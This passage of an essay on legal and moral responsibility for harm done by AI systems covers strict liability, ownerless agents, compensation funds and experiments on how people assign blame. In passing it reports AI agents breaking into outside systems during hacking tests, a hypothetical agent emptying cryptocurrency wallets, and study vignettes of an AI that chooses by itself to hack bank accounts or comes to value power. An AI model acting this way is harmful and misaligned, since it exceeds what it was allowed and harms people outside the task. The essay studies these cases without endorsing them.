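American courts apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, which remain seriously dangerous even when everyone is careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however well she planned the explosion. After the OpenAI break-ins, Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced models are ultrahazardous too, since their makers admit that safeguards are imperfect. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means for such models. A victim could recover the whole loss from either the model's user or the company hosting it, so both would have a strong reason to improve safeguards.

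Porcaro concedes that courts have usually reserved the doctrine for physical harm, so they might not extend it to stolen data. A bigger problem is that "advanced AI" covers activities with very different risks. Suppose that mistakes by a hospital's clerks would kill ten patients and courts would find negligence in four of those cases, while an AI agent doing the same work would kill five. If hospitals were strictly liable for AI but not for clerks, the hospital would pay for five deaths with the agent and four with the clerks, so it would save money by using the clerks even though they would kill twice as many patients. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

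Porcaro's proposal is more convincing for hacking tests like OpenAI's, which put outsiders at risk. Some damage might still be too large for any company to pay for. Henson's *‘I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds’* (2024) combines strict liability with an insurance scheme modelled on the one for American nuclear power stations.

Porcaro does not discuss ownerless agents, but his rule would often leave someone to sue, because an agent has to run on somebody's computers. Liability seems fair if a hosting company knowingly rents computers to agents that nobody is responsible for. It seems much less fair if the agent broke into the computers, since their owner is then a victim too.

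### Dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard take a different approach, inspired by medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held to account for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
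|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

The framework classes the hospital's agent as a pit bull, so the hospital and the developer can both be liable. It does not settle whether they should pay only if they were careless, which is what the family would most need to know. The framework is more useful for ownerless agents, which the other two proposals hardly consider.

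In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock describes how AI agents could end up without an identifiable owner. One agent might delegate to others through thousands of layers until nobody can connect the harm to a person. Or someone might set an agent running and forget about it, which he compares to a stray dog. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a collar naming its owner, and that a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. He also suggests something like incorporation, so that a victim could sue the agent itself, although this would help only if the agent had money.

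The Hugging Face break-in, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf scenario, is a poor example because everyone knows the agents were OpenAI's. They were more like a pit bull that had slipped its lead. Even an ownerless agent differs from a wolf, because somebody built or released it, or built the agent that did. The usual difficulty will be finding that person and proving the connection.

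When an AI agent has no owner, a fund may be a better way to compensate its victims than a search for someone to hold responsible. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The European Union allows member states to run similar schemes for victims of defective products when nobody liable can pay, and prefers that taxpayers do not fund them. A levy on AI developers could pay for the harm that ownerless agents do, though careful developers would then pay for some of the harm caused by careless ones.

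### What payment leaves undone

Payment settles a debt, but it does not change what anyone did. If an insurer compensates the family of the pedestrian Dan hit, Dan is as much to blame as before.

But people may come to treat payment as permission. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in which some nurseries in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. If the hospital's managers saw compensation the same way, they might stop asking whether to expose patients to the risk at all.

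*Just Strict Liability* gives a moral reason for requiring payment even when no one was careless. It argues that handing over the care we owe one another to machines that cannot care is wrong in itself, even when it is efficient and low-risk. The man's family might feel something similar, that the hospital owed him a person's attention and instead gave him a place on a screen. But the argument is hard to accept as a general claim, because a hospital that gave up an agent safer than its clerks would have to justify the extra deaths.

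People also still have a duty to explain the harm after compensation is paid, though that duty can be harder to enforce by then. A negligence trial forces people to say what they did and why. Strict liability is quicker partly because nobody has to ask those questions, and a private settlement can end the matter before anyone finds out what happened. New Zealand separates compensation from investigation. Since 1974 a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about medical care. Under such a system, the man's family could receive money without proving fault, and still ask the commissioner to investigate why one nurse had 300 changes to check.

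## Whom do people blame, and does it matter if no one deserves it?

Even if the family of the man in the hospital case received compensation, they might still want somebody to blame, and so might anyone who reads about his death. Psychologists have begun to measure whom people blame when an AI system does harm. Philosophers disagree about whether it would matter if nobody deserved that blame.

### An AI that robs a bank

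*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself that the best way to do this was to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able than Brown to foresee the losses.

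The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to get the money by breaking into the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When he asked only for money, they rated his at 50 and the AI's at 74. In a third version, he told the AI that he had political plans and wanted to fund a campaign, but asked it for nothing. The AI, which had come to value power, decided to steal. Participants still rated Brown's blame at 49 and the AI's at 73.

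The third version is the most surprising, because Brown did nothing wrong in it and could hardly have foreseen a robbery. Many participants still seem to have put substantial blame on him, though his only contribution was to talk about his plans. However, the ratings varied widely, and some people may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Together, the second and third experiments show how people judge a human and an AI in the same role.

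| What the human or AI did | Average blame if human | Average blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank after a request for money | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. An AI that ordered the hacking scored only 57 for blame, although the story called it "rogue". Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little choice, whereas a person can refuse. The reversed stories were also rather strange, since the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign, and this may have confused participants.

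The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking. The developer had found in tests that its AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the developer had not done enough testing to discover the danger. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Brown's at 36. The developer was therefore blamed about as much when it had missed the danger through too little testing as when it had known about it.

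Brown's blame rating of 36 was lower than the 50 he received for the same request when the story did not mention a developer, even though he had now also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame rating fell to 28.

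Participants rated everyone separately, so they did not have to take blame from Brown to give it to someone else. If they did so anyway, a defendant could look less guilty just because his lawyer described the machinery in more detail. But Carro and Lagnado compared separate groups, whose average age was about 38 in the second experiment and about 45 in the last two. The drop after they added the developer was also only just statistically significant, but the drop in the fifth experiment was larger and harder to put down to chance.

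### Why other studies seem to disagree

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments about cars that a human and a machine drive together. Participants read that such a car had killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) told 513 people about an agent that knowingly risked serious harm. The agent was a person for some participants, a company for others and a robot for the rest. Participants judged all three fairly similarly but blamed the robot somewhat less. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense that blaming a robot for actual harm could let a human escape blame.

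These results conflict less than they seem to. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, only the AI did anything clearly wrong, so it resembles the shared car in which only the machine makes a mistake. When Brown ordered the hacking, both he and the AI did wrong, and people blamed him more, as we would expect from Awad's findings. Stuart and Kneer compared different agents making the same decision, as did the role swap, and in both cases the machine got less blame.

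People still blame humans and machines differently in some cases. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several others. People may expect a machine to save the larger number and forgive a human who can't bring himself to do it. Carro and Lagnado cite other studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved. So there is probably no general answer to whether people blame humans or machines more.

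None of Carro and Lagnado's stories included someone like the nurse, who had to approve what the machine did. Her situation is closer to that of Awad's drivers, who shared control with their cars. If the public thought both she and the agent had made a mistake, it would probably blame her more, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In many of them, people rolled a die and could earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them, and 12–16% when they only set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

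A person who set the machine's goal to profit never had to tell it to lie. The stakes were small and no particular person was hurt, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital or a bank. But they are worrying when combined with Carro and Lagnado's results. Brown's blame rating was 87 when he specified the crime, but only 50 when he asked for money and left the method to the AI. People have a good reason to give vague instructions if doing so makes cheating easier and also attracts less blame.

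Whether Brown deserves the lower rating depends on what he expected, which the story left out. If he suspected that making money "quickly" might involve theft and preferred not to ask, his ignorance was his own fault, and he deserves nearly as much blame as if he had ordered the hacking. If the idea never occurred to him and would not have occurred to most people, he deserves little or no blame.

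### Whether the ratings show who deserves blame

Carro and Lagnado found that participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. They write that this runs counter to the responsibility gap, but that doesn't follow, because a gap exists when nobody deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Brown's rating of 49 for talking about his political plans is better evidence that people make this mistake than that he was guilty.

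The ratings would be stronger evidence of who is responsible if being responsible depended on how people hold one another responsible, as one side argues in the older dispute that Oimann and Tollon describe. Even then, a practice of blaming Brown for a conversation would need some defence.

Experiments like these are still useful to philosophers, who often rely on claims about what almost everyone would say, for instance about a drunk driver. An experiment can show that such a claim is false, or that people's answers change with a detail that should not matter. The experiments are also useful to lawyers, because courts, and in some countries juries, often use common sense to decide what caused a harm. But participants knew for certain what Brown had asked for and what the AI had decided. A real inquiry has to find these things out, and people may settle on someone to blame before it does.

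### Someone to punish

Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that autonomous machines will often leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. He distinguishes this from a gap in compensation, which he thinks insurance and strict liability can close fairly easily.

Danaher's argument begins with psychological experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when they lose something by doing so. People also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems, even when they say that punishment should deter crime. Danaher expects them to look for an offender to punish in the same way when a robot does serious harm.

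He thinks people will often find no one who deserves the blame. The robot probably lacks the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that an offender needs, and punishing it might not satisfy anyone. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people were not content with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer. The people who made the robot, meanwhile, may not have intended the harm or been reckless about it.

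Danaher also holds that people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, which excludes ordinary carelessness. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when someone is to blame. If the hospital's managers were merely careless about the nurse's workload, they might deserve criticism and owe the family an apology. But on Danaher's view they would not deserve punishment, which the family might find very hard to accept.

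People might then punish the wrong person. Danaher mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. A rule that made executives answer for whatever their robots did could produce similar injustices. Companies might also try to shift the blame to their robots. In one study that Danaher cites, people held a robot more responsible the more human it looked, so a manufacturer could give its robots faces.

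The other danger is that people will lose trust in the law if courts repeatedly find that nobody deserves punishment, and some may take revenge themselves. This prediction relies on the theory that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment. Danaher also discusses critics of the theory, who think these intuitions vary between cultures and can change. If they are right, people might learn to accept some deaths caused by AI as accidents. Danaher adds that opponents of retribution could use such cases to argue for a less punitive system.

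Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have had little trouble finding someone to blame, which suggests that scapegoating may be a more immediate danger than unsatisfied anger. But Carro and Lagnado asked them to rate blame, not to say whether anyone should go to prison or whether they would be content if only the AI suffered the consequences.

### When does a gap arise, and why is it bad?

Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that people who worry about such gaps have not shown when they arise or why they would be bad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and denies that autonomous AI causes any responsibility gap.

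Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle alone and sends it out without trying to anticipate what could go wrong. It injures bystanders. She could not control or predict what it did, but she is to blame because she took no care. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted people to get hurt. So a responsibility gap can exist only if everyone behind the machine was careful and meant no harm. Königs asks what conduct would then be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one, and he thinks nobody has given a clear answer.

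The best reply uses Himmelreich's test, which compares the machine with a human instead of an ordinary machine. An inattentive clerk who moved the man down eight places would have been to blame, but a thoroughly tested and properly supervised AI agent might make the same change. Kiener's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* describes such accidents, which are bad luck and do not reflect poorly on anyone's character or judgment. Nobody is to blame for the agent's change, because a machine now makes a decision a person used to make.

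Königs objects to this test because whether a human would have been responsible depends on details that the test leaves open. But we can specify that the clerk had the man's record in front of her, enough time to read it and no excuse. This reply works only for mistakes that an attentive person would not have made, since a clerk who made an honest and reasonable mistake would have been blameless too. Moving a man with unexplained stomach pain from third place to eleventh for no reason looks like a mistake that an attentive person would not have made. Even with this limit, the reply leaves far fewer gaps than Matthias expected.

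Königs also challenges those who worry about a gap to show that it would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs answers that there is no gap when people have been careless, so we can still blame, sue or punish them. This is a good answer as long as others can tell who was careless. Königs admits that this is hard with new technology, and that some people will escape blame they deserve. Companies might then take less care, even if there is no gap in his sense.

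Sparrow thinks that killing enemies when no one is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. Königs replies that governments can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as building monuments. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and that this might even be a reason to use autonomous weapons if the weapons made fewer mistakes.

He also finds it odd to want more people to be blameworthy just so that others can satisfy a frustrated wish to blame someone. He is right, but this doesn't answer Danaher's worry about scapegoats. An innocent person suffers when others blame her, whether or not their wish to blame someone deserves sympathy. A gap can therefore be bad for whoever is close to the harm, as the nurse was. The remedy may be to explain publicly why nobody deserves blame, instead of finding someone who does.

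### Giving tragic choices to a machine

Danaher later came to think that some gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses choices in which moral obligations conflict, so that a person must fail to meet at least one. For example, a doctor with two dying patients, aged 50 and 80, can save only one. She may have a good reason to save the younger patient and still feel guilty about the older one, whose family may blame her.

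People can tell themselves that such a choice was not really tragic, accept the burden of making it, or pass it to someone else. Passing it on often just moves the distress. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at horrifying material so that its users do not have to. Danaher assumes that today's machines feel no distress, so giving them tragic choices could spare everyone that distress. But it spares the doctor only if nobody traces the machine's choice back to her, so on this view the responsibility gap is what relieves her.

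Danaher limits the argument to reliable systems and to choices that really are tragic. He also warns that people who hand over too many decisions may get worse at making moral judgments.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegation does not remove responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless, and that people arguably should not be held responsible for the outcomes of tragic choices in the first place.

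This reply weakens the case for using a machine. If the doctor does not deserve blame for saving one patient instead of the other, people should stop blaming her, and she could keep making the decision herself. Danaher could rightly answer that people often feel guilty even when they know they did nothing wrong, so a machine might help doctors who have to make many such choices.

Danaher also suggests that it can be better not to see how a machine weighed the competing considerations, because making trade-offs explicit may increase the burden on whoever has to approve them. This is harder to accept. Moving the man from third place to eleventh was probably a mistake rather than a tragic choice. If the hospital had deliberately hidden how its agent weighed patients, nobody could have told which it was, and the managers could have called every death in the queue the result of a tragic choice.

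### Answering without being to blame

The man's family may also want someone to talk to. Kiener thinks that if nobody is answerable for what an AI system does, the people it harms lose the chance for a moral conversation, in which they can ask for an explanation from someone who owes them one. He has proposed two ways to preserve it.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that a person can make herself answerable for a harm, even after it has happened, just by saying so, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. But he does not think she can take on blame this way, so he rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that military commanders volunteer for it. A commander who was at fault is to blame whether or not she agreed to be, and agreeing cannot make her blameworthy if she was not at fault, just as someone does not deserve hatred merely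 because she says she does.

The hospital's director could make herself answerable in this way before anyone knew who was at fault. Kiener admits that the effect may be limited. The wrong person may also volunteer. A patient who consents to an operation gives up a claim of her own, but a director who steps forward also affects what the family can expect from others. If people treated the matter as settled once she had apologised, the managers who set the nurse's workload might never have to explain themselves. Her offer should therefore give the family one more person who answers to them, without releasing anyone else.

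Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. In his view, everyone who helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm bears strict moral answerability, which does not depend on fault. He bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and fails to, the reason still applies. He should take them tomorrow or, if he can't, make it up to them some other way. Similarly, someone who tried to prevent a harm and failed should do the next best thing, which includes acknowledging her part and explaining what she did to prevent it.

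When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, many people may be answerable, from the engineers who wrote its software to the designers who decided which warnings its user would see. Kiener thinks the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them.

But a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. If twenty people, including the nurse, each truthfully tell the family that they did their best, the family may still not know why the man died. Kiener says a blameless person's answer can be short, which is fair to the nurse as long as the family and the public accept it. Brown's ratings give some reason to doubt that they would.

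Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that the debate pays too much attention to control and knowledge. Research in psychology suggests that people often have limited control over their behaviour and limited knowledge of why they act, yet we hold them responsible, partly because this helps them to act better in future. It works because people are vulnerable to one another. The family's anger can hurt the nurse, and she may change how she works as a result. An AI system is not vulnerable to the family's demands in this way, and Vallor and Vierkant think this difference is the gap that deserves attention.

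Vallor and Vierkant are right that people have less reason to improve when no one's complaints can reach them. But the people who are easiest to complain to are not always the ones who should face the complaints. The nurse may have to meet the family in the ward, while the managers stay in their offices and the developer's engineers work in another country. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that society should make the managers and engineers easier to reach, for example by requiring them to meet the families of patients who die. To decide who should attend, however, the hospital would need to ask who could have prevented the death and who should have seen it coming, which are questions about control and knowledge.
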